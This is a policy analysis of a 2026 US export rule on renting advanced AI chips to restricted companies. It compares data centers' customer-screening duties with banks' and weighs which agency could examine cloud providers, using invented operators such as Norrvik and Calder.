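BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly. They must find out whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of data centers' checks on their own customers.

If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This gives a data center that wants more chips a reason to disclose, but it does less against false documents, because a convincing forgery does not raise this red flag.

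Without the presumption, BIS would have to show that the supplier had knowledge. The export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, so a supplier cannot defend itself by ignoring obvious signs.

When a supplier ships chips without a license, it must tell the recipient about the 12 million limit, the need for BIS's permission to exceed that limit for restricted companies, and BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The supplier must also keep a record of the notice, so a data center that later rents to a restricted company will find it hard to claim that it wasn't warned.

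The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk there of chips reaching prohibited users. Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if someone files monthly reports with BIS that identify the parties and their ultimate parents. According to Katten, the American recipient must file these reports, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and WilmerHale, the supplier must.

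Like banks' cash reports, these monthly reports are due whether or not anyone suspects a violation. But BIS learns from them only who received the chips, not who is renting them.

### A customer with an opaque owner

Norrvik, an invented operator in Sweden, has 4,000 H100s. It rents 1,000 of them to Ostrea Labs, a company registered in Singapore, for $17.5 million a year at the assumed rent. The rented chips total 16 million TPP, so Norrvik needs a license if Ostrea is a restricted company.

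Ostrea has provided its registration certificate and its director's passport, both genuine, and it is not on any government list. Its only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, and Ostrea will not say who owns that company. A bank would have to ask for the names of any large shareholders. Norrvik has to find out where Ostrea's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls Ostrea, even through other companies.

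In December 2026 Norrvik orders another 2,000 chips. The supplier asks to see Norrvik's customer checks, but Norrvik has nothing on Ostrea's owner because Ostrea has not identified it. The supplier cannot safely ship without a license, which puts Norrvik's expansion at risk.

Norrvik could insist on an answer, but its contract may not entitle it to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need. Ending the contract would cost Norrvik a quarter of its revenue if all its chips are rented at the same price. Bank of America's compliance staff faced similar resistance over the car-auction businesses.

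Suppose Ostrea relents and proves that its owner is a Singaporean investor with no ties to a restricted country. It also mentions that it uses the chips to train models for a robotics company in Shanghai. Norrvik now knows that it is providing computing power for a restricted company and needs a license to continue. If Ostrea hadn't mentioned its clients, Norrvik might never have found out, because the ownership papers don't list them.

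Norrvik might instead cut Ostrea to 700 chips, or 11.2 million TPP, which would take the contract below the limit. Ostrea could then rent the other 300 from someone else. A restricted company could even rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators, 3,500 in all, without any contract exceeding the limit. Bank customers do much the same when they break up cash deposits, but banks have to look for the pattern and report it. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no such duty for data centers, and each operator would see only its own 700 chips.

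An older restriction already covers some of these arrangements. BIS interprets it as requiring a license when a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power, whatever the total. A restricted tenant using 700 chips would therefore require a license under this rule at a site with 1,200 chips, but not at Norrvik.

The case of Megaspeed, a chip buyer, shows why name checks are not enough. The US government has wanted to put the company on a special entity list, according to TechCrunch's reporting as relayed by The Vanguard USA. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties to which exports need a license. An official's wish to list a company does not prove that it broke any rule. But a supplier that only checks names against the list won't flag a buyer until the government lists it, even if officials already distrust it.

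### The 90-day transition

Data centers that were already providing more than the limit to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that do not obtain one "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. WilmerHale notes that BIS asks centers that provide "significant" computing power to get a license but doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though the word seems to mean the 12 million limit. BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. An operator that applies must also tell BIS about its restricted customers, and may learn that BIS thinks the operator has been breaking the law for years.

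### How the duties compare with a bank's

| Duty | Bank under the Bank Secrecy Act | Overseas data center under the BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look behind the customer | Identify anyone with at least 25% of the equity, and one manager | Look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country |
| Look at the customer's own customers | No general duty | Get a license if it knows that the customer is serving a restricted company |
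| Act on suspicion | File a SAR | Resolve the doubt, get a license or refuse the business |
| Run a written program and have it independently tested | Required | Not mentioned in BIS's summary of the rule |
| Undergo recurring examinations | Required | Not mentioned in BIS's summary of the rule |

Law firms list licenses, customer checks, notices, records and reports as the duties of suppliers and data centers. Their summaries can leave out details, so a company should check the full regulation before concluding that it needs no formal program. The central violation under the BIS rule is moving or using chips without a necessary license, whereas a bank can be in violation because its program is poor, even if nobody has laundered money through it.

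BIS asked for more in January 2026, when it set conditions for certain chip sales to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. BIS also used to approve data centers in advance if they met security and other requirements, so that American exporters could ship to them without a separate license each time, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded*. The new rule abolished that program, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

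Without routine examinations, chip suppliers do most of the checking. Their potential liability for a bad shipment gives them a strong reason to ask questions, but they also want to make the sale. They ask when a data center is buying, so an operator that has all the chips it needs might go years without showing its customer files to anyone. If Norrvik had never ordered the extra 2,000 chips, no supplier would have asked about Ostrea. A government examiner could ask at any time, but Congress or the administration would first have to decide which agency should conduct the examinations.

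### Does export law cover renting?

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. When a data center rents out computing power, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results. BIS used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity" was not subject to its regulations, because the provider does not ship anything to the user. WilmerHale notes that the new rule departs from this widely cited advice and questions whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule.

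The critics' best evidence is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that BIS supported and that Congress described as expanding the power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill won support from both parties but had not become law by mid-November 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

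BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Since October 2023, its regulations have restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that these restrictions always covered chips in third countries that serve a Chinese company remotely. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule never expressly said so, and that companies could therefore be liable for rentals they thought were legal. BIS is encouraging companies to disclose violations voluntarily.

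BIS's earlier statements fit the critics' account better. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). If large rentals to Chinese companies had already been illegal in general, BIS would have had little reason to limit the warning to those uses. Guidance reported in June 2026 confirmed that chips destined for restricted companies required a license worldwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). That leaves open whether a chip is "destined for" a company that only rents time on it.

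BIS has a stronger legal case for the rule when a supplier ships chips and already knows who will use them, because the chips are physically exported and export controls often depend on the buyer's plans. Its case is weaker when a data center like Norrvik already has its chips and takes on a new customer. BIS calls that a transfer, although no hardware moves.

An operator might win that argument in court and still choose to comply, because BIS can refuse to license its next chip shipment or put it on the Entity List. A data center that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers. New York's bank regulator had similar power over consultants.

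## Which agency could examine cloud providers

No American agency regularly examines how compute providers screen their customers. An examiner would need the legal power to enter a site and demand records, enough staff and money, the skill to read technical logs, and the ability to work abroad. It should also have few reasons to be lenient or harsh. Each candidate agency fails to meet at least one of these five requirements.

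Norrvik, the invented operator in Sweden, would be hard for any of these agencies to examine. Its tenant Ostrea Labs rents 1,000 of its 4,000 chips and will not disclose its owners. An examiner would have to get access to a Swedish company's records, read the file on Ostrea and compare it with how the chips were being used.

### BIS, which already enforces the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and it already has much of the legal power an examiner needs. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it demand records from anyone subject to its rules, issue subpoenas and inspect goods after they have left the country. It carries out these inspections through end-use checks, in which officers visit a foreign buyer to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised. The *BIS FY2026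 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks a critical element of the bureau's work. Officers made over 1,400 of them in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

An ordinary end-use check at Norrvik could reveal that chips had been smuggled to China, because the officer would find empty racks, but it would reveal little about a Chinese company renting them. Rented chips stay where they are, so the officer would count 4,000 and could leave satisfied. To learn anything about Ostrea, the officer would have to ask for customer files and usage logs, and reviewing those takes different training.

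BIS could make such visits a condition of the licenses that some existing data centers now need. That would cover operators that apply, but one like Norrvik may convince itself that it doesn't need a license. BIS's authority over rentals is also in dispute. Its earlier advice, issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, was that rentals lay outside its rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a court held that BIS cannot regulate rentals, BIS would have little basis for examining how operators screen tenants.

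Staff is a bigger problem. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress as head of BIS that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for a large increase:

| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The current 25 is a recent improvement. According to the House amendment, there were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and dozens of countries had none assigned.

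Most of the new posts would go to people who investigate crimes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 agents and 57 staff to generate leads and prosecute cases, along with the 40 officers abroad. BIS also wants 38 engineers to make technical assessments for licensing and testify in criminal cases, but none of the posts described here is for routine examination.

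A rough estimate is that examining operators abroad every year would take 80 full-time examiners and cost $33 million a year. This assumes that 300 of them rent out enough chips to matter, that a team of four spends three weeks on each, and that examiners work 45 weeks a year. It also assumes the enforcement unit's current average cost of about $408,000 per position. The 80 examiners would equal more than a quarter of the unit's present positions. Examining each operator every third year would cut the cost to $11 million.

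BIS may not know how many people it needs. GAO found that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but that it had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs each year for the budget request.

The case for enlarging BIS rests partly on the scale of smuggling. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues for more officers on the ground and better technical systems because smugglers have moved billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, often through shell companies in places with little enforcement. Critics mostly question how BIS would spend the money. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* objects that the budget request does nothing to build up licensing, outreach and guidance for exporters. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,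 likewise describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement while engaging less with industry. This objection matters more for examinations than for criminal cases, because an examiner who wants Norrvik to fix its customer files has to explain what a good file looks like.

BIS defends its budget by pointing to the money its cases bring in, which could also distort its choice of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Peters (2026), the BIS official in charge of enforcement, made a similar point with figures for fiscal 2025. His unit had $87 million that year, and its cases produced $192 million in penalties, over $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution.

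Examinations would score poorly on that measure. Peters also testified that the maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If Norrvik broke one record-keeping rule with no transaction attached, the maximum would be about half a percent of its $70 million in annual rent. In February 2026, BIS reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment. A settlement like that would do far more for the budget case than a hundred visits to data centers, even if the visits prevented more harm.

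One BIS office does work that is closer to routine supervision. It administers a rule that keeps software and parts from China and other adversaries out of American cars. Kessler expects that work to become more routine, after which BIS may write rules for other technology supply chains. He asked for no extra staff for the office.

### The Treasury and FinCEN

The Treasury has an unusual stake in the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale reads that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If BIS was reluctant to issue it, it may also be reluctant to examine cloud providers.

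FinCEN has the most relevant experience in tracing a customer's owners and collecting reports from thousands of firms. This experience could help catch a restricted company that splits its rentals among unconnected operators to stay under the limit. If every operator reported its large tenants to one database, as banks report large cash transactions, an analyst could add up each company's contracts.

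Cloud providers are not financial institutions, and the BSA gives FinCEN no authority over them. The Treasury can extend the Act to businesses whose activities resemble those it already covers, such as sending money, but including the rental of processors on those grounds would be hard to justify, so Congress would need to pass a new law. FinCEN would also have to find an agency with engineers to do the examinations. The IRS's record with money transmitters shows that examinations can suffer when the agency doing them has a different main job.

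The Treasury also has a political conflict of interest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led trade talks with China in 2025, and access to American chips is an obvious thing to bargain over. An examiner in his department could come under pressure to examine cloud providers more or less strictly depending on how the talks were going.

### The bank agencies and the Bank Service Company Act

Bank regulators can already examine some of the work that cloud providers do for banks. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company for certain work, such as bookkeeping or data processing, the bank's federal regulator may examine that work "to the same extent" as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must also notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

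If Larkfield, the invented bank, moved its payment records to a cloud provider, the FDIC could ask the provider how it protects those records, who can access them and how it would restore them after a failure. The FDIC would not need the provider's consent or any suspicion of wrongdoing. This is much closer to an examination than anything BIS does now.

The power covers only the work a provider does for banks, though. An FDIC examiner would have no reason under the Act to open the file of a robotics company renting chips from the same provider. The Act does not cover providers without bank customers, and many companies that specialize in renting AI chips may have few such customers. Congress could extend the Act to customer screening, but then examiners trained to judge the safety of banks would be enforcing export controls on companies that most of them have never visited.

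The bank agencies would have fewer conflicts of interest than most candidates, because they neither promote chip exports nor depend on cloud providers for fees. They also have a large, trained workforce. But they are weak in technical skill with AI chips and in reach abroad. Since November 2026, the OCC and FDIC have also emphasized risks that cause financial harm. That focus could miss a cloud provider renting chips to a Chinese military supplier, because the business could be very profitable.

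### How European supervisors oversee cloud providers

The European Union has gone further than the United States in supervising the companies that provide computing to banks. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU-level regulators for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets jointly name technology providers as critical and supervise them directly, as Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) explains.

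To decide which technology providers were critical, the European Supervisory Authorities first collected the registers that financial firms must keep of their contracts for digital services, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then weighed how many firms relied on each provider, the importance of those firms and of the functions it supported, and how hard the provider would be to replace.

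On November 18, 2025, they designated 19 companies. The list in PwC Legal's summary includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, the data-center operators Equinix and InterXion, and IT firms such as Accenture and IBM. None of the 19 has renting AI chips as its main business. Norrvik would not be designated unless many European banks came to depend on it.

RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* reports that each designated provider must appoint a legal entity as its contact with the regulators and pay annual oversight fees. One of the three regulators leads the oversight of each provider, and joint teams carry out the assessments.

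DORA gives the lead regulator three main tools:

- It can demand documents and data, including contracts, policies and the results of security audits.
- It can investigate, which includes copying records and interviewing staff.
- It can inspect the provider's offices and data centers.

A provider that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a provider with €100 billion in annual revenue, the penalty could reach about €2.7 million a day and roughly €500 million in total. That is half a percent of a year's revenue, enough to make even a very large company comply.

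The regulators have much less power after the inspection. They can recommend changes, and the provider must either agree or explain why not. If it refuses, they can publish the refusal, and as a last resort national regulators can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. So the main pressure on providers comes through their customers. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the European Central Bank tells banks about risks found at their providers, and the banks remain responsible for dealing with them.

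Outside the EU, the regulators can inspect only if the provider consents and the local authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, note that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary in Ireland can be fined for refusing to answer, but it may not hold the records the regulators need if engineers in Seattle run the system.

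After a year, the results are hard to judge. A joint statement by the three regulators on July 31, 2026 included an update on current and planned oversight of critical providers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU watchdogs demand AI risk crackdown to protect financial sector resilience*. It was mostly guidance for financial firms on managing the cyber risks of advanced AI models, and Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that it put no new legal duties on providers. On November 19, 2026, the European Central Bank announced that its priorities for 2027 to 2029 would include reviewing banks' dependence on cloud services. Neither account reports a finding from inside a cloud provider.

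DORA is about whether banks can keep working when a supplier fails. It does not require a cloud provider to identify its other customers, so an inspector could find no fault with Amazon without learning anything about a tenant like Ostrea. But it shows that a government can get the largest cloud companies to accept direct supervision, fees and site visits when their customers are regulated firms that might otherwise have to stop using them.

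Compute regulators could use chip sales in a similar way. DORA requires financial firms to write audit and inspection rights into their contracts with technology providers. American chip suppliers could put the same kind of rights in their contracts with data centers, including a right for government examiners to visit. Norrvik would then have agreed to inspection when it bought its chips, whether or not it applied for a license. Sweden could still object to foreign officials carrying out the inspections.

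### CAISI and the engineers

Commerce also has a small center with the technical skill that the other agencies lack. In June 2025 the department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and assigned it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models. An engineer who tests models is more likely than a bank examiner to notice that a tenant's usage looks like months of training a model rather than running a website that answers questions.

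CAISI has no power to enter a data center or demand records. It also depends on developers' goodwill to get models to test, and some of the largest developers belong to companies that rent out computing power. If an inspector's report embarrassed one of these companies, CAISI could lose access to its next model. CAISI could lend engineers to another agency's examinations with less risk to its agreements with developers, provided that the other agency made the decisions.

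Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) is the best-known proposal for giving this work to the Commerce Department. It recommends that the department build its own capacity to design, run and enforce a customer-screening scheme, working closely with industry and drawing on expertise elsewhere in government. Providers would keep records and report customers that match the government's high-risk profiles. The scheme would begin with providers in the United States, which the 2026 rule on overseas data centers mostly does not cover.

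Egan and Heim argue for working with industry on practical grounds. Providers already measure each customer's chip-hours for billing, and the government would need their help to turn that billing data into a threshold. But the companies helping to write the standard would later be examined against it. Egan and Heim also acknowledge that control through providers is imperfect. They opposed an outright ban on Chinese companies' access, partly because American cloud companies could lose business and China could be pushed toward its own suppliers. An examiner inside the Commerce Department would probably hear that concern often.

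### An industry body

An industry body could raise its own money and hire engineers at market salaries. It could also inspect firms abroad more easily than an agency could, because a member in Sweden, for example, would agree to inspections by contract. FINRA, one such body, examines thousands of firms under a government agency's supervision.

Membership in a private examining body would have to be compulsory in practice, or only careful providers would join. BIS could do this by letting only members buy advanced chips without a license. But a private body that could cut a company off from chips would hold a great deal of government power, and critics are already challenging FINRA in court over lesser powers.

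Conflicts of interest could also be worse than at FINRA if a few companies owned most of the chips. If an industry body charged fees by the number of chips, and three members owned 70% of them, those three would pay most of its budget while its examiners collected the customer lists of smaller rivals. The body could keep examiners' files from members, but it would still need members' cooperation to catch a customer who splits its rentals among providers. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law, so that competitors can exchange warnings without sharing prices or customers.

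### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors could start soonest, because cloud providers already hire them. Many providers give business customers an auditor's report, called a SOC 2, on areas such as security and availability. The auditor checks how the provider protects customers' data but not who the customers are. A new standard could add that check, and large audit firms have offices in most of the relevant countries.

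BIS already relies on private testers for hardware. Its January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China requires independent testing in the United States to confirm each product's performance, according to the Federal Register. Different laboratories should get nearly the same result when they measure a chip's speed, but auditors reading Ostrea's file could honestly disagree about whether its silence about its owner is a reason to refuse its business.

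A paying client can use that room for judgment to influence the result, as New York found with banks' consultants. A license that the government could withdraw would help, since an audit firm would then risk its whole business in the field to please one provider. But the Gujarat trial suggests that the regulator should also choose and pay the auditors and repeat some of their work. The regulator would need staff to do that and to read the reports, so private auditors reduce the number of examiners the government needs but don't replace them entirely.

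### What each choice gives up

| Candidate | Power to enter and demand records | Staff and budget | Technical skill | Reach abroad | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong for exported chips, disputed for rentals | 299 enforcement positions, already overloaded | Some engineers, with 38 more requested | 25 officials, who need host countries' cooperation | Budget case built on fines; Commerce also promotes American technology |
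| Treasury and FinCEN | None over cloud providers without a new law | Would probably delegate examinations | Strong on ownership, weak on computing | Experience with foreign firms, mostly through investigations | Trade talks with China |
| Bank agencies | Strong, but only for work done for banks | Large trained workforce with other duties | Strong on security and records, weak on AI chips | Limited | Few |
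| CAISI | None | Small | Strongest | Limited | Needs developers' goodwill |
| Industry body | By contract, if membership is compulsory | Fees from members | Could hire it | Good | Largest members pay most of the costs |
| Licensed auditors | By contract | Fees from providers | Varies by firm | Good | Client pays, unless a regulator assigns and pays |

The government could divide the work among several of these agencies, for example by having BIS license the auditors, FinCEN run the database and CAISI lend engineers. Each handover would take time, though, as IRS referrals to FinCEN did, and a company could finish training a large AI model while its case moved between agencies.

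Putting everything in BIS would avoid the handovers, but the same agency would then examine operators and prosecute them. An operator that expects every visit to lead to a case will show the examiner as little as possible. BIS could separate its examiners from its agents, as the IRS does, and promise lighter treatment for faults that operators disclose. Operators would then probably reveal more of their honest mistakes, but some careless operators would get off lightly.

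The harder choice is whether to start now or wait for a firmer legal basis. BIS could make inspection a condition of new licenses within months, and operators that want more chips would mostly accept. If Congress passed a law first, examiners could visit every large provider, including those in the United States, and operators would be less likely to stop them in court. But Congress has yet to pass even the narrower Remote Access Security Act, and Norrvik's contract with Ostrea is already in effect.

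## How an examination of a cloud provider's customer screening could work

Any agency that examines cloud providers will have to decide what its examiners test. The bank cases can guide that choice, because reviewers in those cases tested different things and some missed much more than others.

### What reviewers tested in the bank cases

| Firm | Who examined it | What the reviewers tested | Who paid the reviewers | What went unseen or unreported, and for how long |
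|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | OCC | Groups of alerts just below the bank's line | The bank | Nearly 8,900 unfiled SARs, under a line the bank kept until December 2023 |
| HSBC | American and British regulators | The whole program, year by year | The bank | Managers' pressure on auditors, which the monitor reported two years into the settlement |
| TD Bank | Federal bank regulators | The monitoring program, through internal audits | The bank | $18.3 trillion of transactions, over more than six years |
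| Standard Chartered | New York's DFS | Past payments that might have broken sanctions | The bank | Rising figures for Dubai, which DFS published three years after it settled |
| Small money services businesses | IRS | The written program and a few transactions | Taxpayers | Customers who split transfers among shops, for an unknown time |
| Binance | No federal examiner | 31 accounts and no transactions | Binance | Well over 100,000 suspicious transactions, until a penalty six years after it opened |
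| Coinbase | New York's DFS | Customer files, monitoring and a backlog of alerts | DFS for the examination, Coinbase for the outside reviewers | More than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old |
| UBS Financial Services | FINRA | A manual report, then new software | UBS | More than 61,500 poorly monitored wires, over four and a half years |

Firms paid at least some of the reviewers in seven of these eight cases, but that alone doesn't explain the failures. Bank of America's testers and HSBC's monitor both found serious problems while the banks were paying them.

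Some of the worst gaps, such as Binance's email-only customers and UBS's missing wires, arose when reviewers worked from a list that the firm's own system produced. An examiner of a cloud provider should therefore start from a list that the screening team did not write.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim drew on banking when they proposed customer checks for compute providers in 2023. Their scheme would cover only customers who used enough computing power to train the most capable AI models. They suggested an initial threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. A provider would add up each customer's use from billing records and issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

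The provider's checks would resemble a bank's. The provider would collect incorporation papers, the names of directors, and identity details for anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. Afterward, it would watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose.

Egan and Heim also took warnings from finance. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed many more reports and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim therefore recommend coaching as well as meaningful penalties for deliberate violations. They expect some AI developers to split large projects into pieces below the threshold, much as bank customers split cash deposits.

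They leave open how a regulator would find out that a provider was screening badly. They suggest that the government could pay whistleblowers and make spot checks, but they do not design a routine examination.

### Starting from the chips

Calder, a hypothetical cloud provider, has 10,000 customer accounts and 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips. For H100s, the BIS limit is 750 chips. Examiners start with Calder's purchase and billing records. They confirm the purchases with its suppliers, then account for every chip.

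| Where the chips are | Chips |
|---|---|
| 80 accounts that rent at least 375 each | 40,000 |
| 9,920 smaller accounts | 12,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 5,000 |
| Unexplained | 3,000 |

The unexplained chips may be harmless if, for example, Calder's own engineers are using them. But 3,000 chips are enough for four tenants at the BIS limit, and reading customer files would not reveal a tenant who had no file.

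The examiners review all 80 large accounts and a random 120 of the others. They set the threshold for a large account at 375 chips, half the BIS limit, because a restricted company may split its rentals among several accounts. For the same reason, they add together the rentals of accounts that share an owner or a means of payment.

The BIS limit brings in much smaller customers than earlier proposals did. BSA (2024), a software trade group that shares its initials with the Bank Secrecy Act, suggested that reporting should start at 10²⁶ operations, a figure from a 2023 executive order. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Running without a break for a year, 750 of them would do

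750 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

A tenant at the BIS limit would need more than four years to reach the trade group's threshold.

### Checking owners and usage

For each sampled account, an examiner traces the owners through company registers before opening Calder's file, so that the file doesn't influence the answer. Some trails will end at a secretive holding company, as happened with Ostrea Labs when it rented from Norrvik. In those cases, the examiner checks whether Calder kept asking. Egan and Heim suggest that a customer with unclear funding might have to explain it or lose access.

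Calder might also have backdated the files, as Canaccord allegedly did. Cloud examiners can check for this because BIS expects chip suppliers to keep their own records of a data center's customer checks. If Calder bought chips in March, the examiner can compare the records the supplier received then with the files Calder produces in September.

Next the examiner compares each customer's stated purpose with its usage. According to Egan and Heim, a provider can make this comparison without reading customers' data, because it already knows what type of cluster each customer ordered, how the chips connect and how many hours it billed.

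Suppose a tenant says it runs a chatbot for shops in Singapore. Its chips should be busiest when people are shopping. Training a large model, by contrast, keeps many closely connected chips busy day and night, often for weeks. If the tenant ordered 1,000 chips in one fast cluster and the traffic between them never falls, the examiner has reason to ask questions.

A mismatch is not proof, because the chatbot might have customers in every time zone. Billing records may not help much either, because a tenant who reserves 1,000 chips for 30 days pays for 720,000 chip-hours whether the chips are working or idle. Egan and Heim acknowledge that it isn't always clear what a customer is doing, and they treat network traffic as a subject for more research.

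### What the flags reveal

Suppose 20 of Calder's 10,000 accounts are fronts for restricted companies. Its screening flags 16 of them, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980, which is 499 accounts. Calder's staff therefore have 515 flags to review, and the share that are real is

16 ÷ 515 ≈ 3%.

Although the screening catches 80% of the fronts, an examiner who read those files would find that 97% were false alarms and might conclude that the screening was poor. The number of flags would not help the examiner judge it either. If the screening caught only four fronts, Calder would have 503 flags instead of 515, a difference nobody would notice.

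Below-threshold sampling worked at Bank of America because about 40% of the groups just under the line deserved a SAR. At Calder, only four of the 9,485 accounts that passed screening are fronts. The chance that a random sample of 300 would include at least one is

1 − (1 − 4 ÷ 9,485)³⁰⁰ ≈ 12%.

Examiners would have to investigate about 5,000 accounts to raise that chance to 95%. Rechecking all 80 large accounts makes more sense, because it would cover any missed front that rents at least 375 chips. Smaller fronts would probably stay hidden, but each would have less computing power.

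### Planting test customers

Examiners can measure detection more directly by creating front companies themselves, as researchers did when they posed as buyers of shell companies. Suppose the agency invents 20 companies, and each applies to Calder for 800 chips at some point during a year. Some present forged certificates. Others have genuine papers but hide their owner, or admit to a client in Shanghai only if asked. Calder passes a test if it discovers the problem and refuses the customer or seeks a license.

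Calder catches 16 of the 20, a detection rate of 80%. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, and for a sample this small the simple margin of error used for larger samples is unreliable. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the range is roughly 58% to 92%. If Calder caught 80 of 100, it would narrow to 71% to 87%.

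Even 20 tests can expose a very weak provider. A provider that normally caught half of all front companies would catch 16 or more out of 20 less than 1% of the time.

The result applies only to the kinds of front company that the agency invents. A real one with an office, staff and several years of accounts might be harder to spot. Calder could also score 100% by refusing every unfamiliar company, so examiners should plant honest customers too, such as a new firm with a foreign investor and an unusual but lawful project. They should then measure the share of these that Calder turns away.

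Testing the screening costs little, because the invented company can withdraw before it receives any chips. Testing the usage monitoring requires renting them. At the assumed $2 an hour per chip, renting 800 chips for a week would cost about $270,000. Twenty such tests would cost $5.4 million unless Calder refunded the rent, so examiners might run two or three. Using forged papers could also break the law in the country where the provider operates, so an American agency would need the local government's agreement.

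A year later, examiners should repeat the tests that Calder failed, a step FinCEN's 2018 settlement with UBS lacked.

### Would paperwork crowd out detection?

Compute providers have a large advantage over banks because few of their customers need close review. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less computing power than the threshold they propose or far more. They also note that very large orders usually go through a sales team, so someone at the provider already talks to the customer. If Calder spent 40 hours a year on each of its 80 large accounts, the work would take about two people, whereas Bank of America expected to need 750 more staff when it lowered its own threshold.

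Usage records also help because they show how many chips a customer has and for how long, whereas a bank often cannot tell what a payment was for.

Detection is also harder because Norrvik might have ten large tenants and go years without a front among them. Its staff would rarely learn whether they had been right to accept a customer, and a complete file would be the only sign of good work that they or an examiner could see. Banks get at least some feedback from subpoenas. The government could tell a provider when an accepted customer turned out to be a front, but might prefer to keep an investigation secret. Test customers would give staff some of this feedback, provided the examiners explained the results afterward.

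Even a diligent provider may be unable to see a reseller's clients, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. Examiners could respond by demanding a signed statement from every reseller, but the provider could collect them all without learning anything new.

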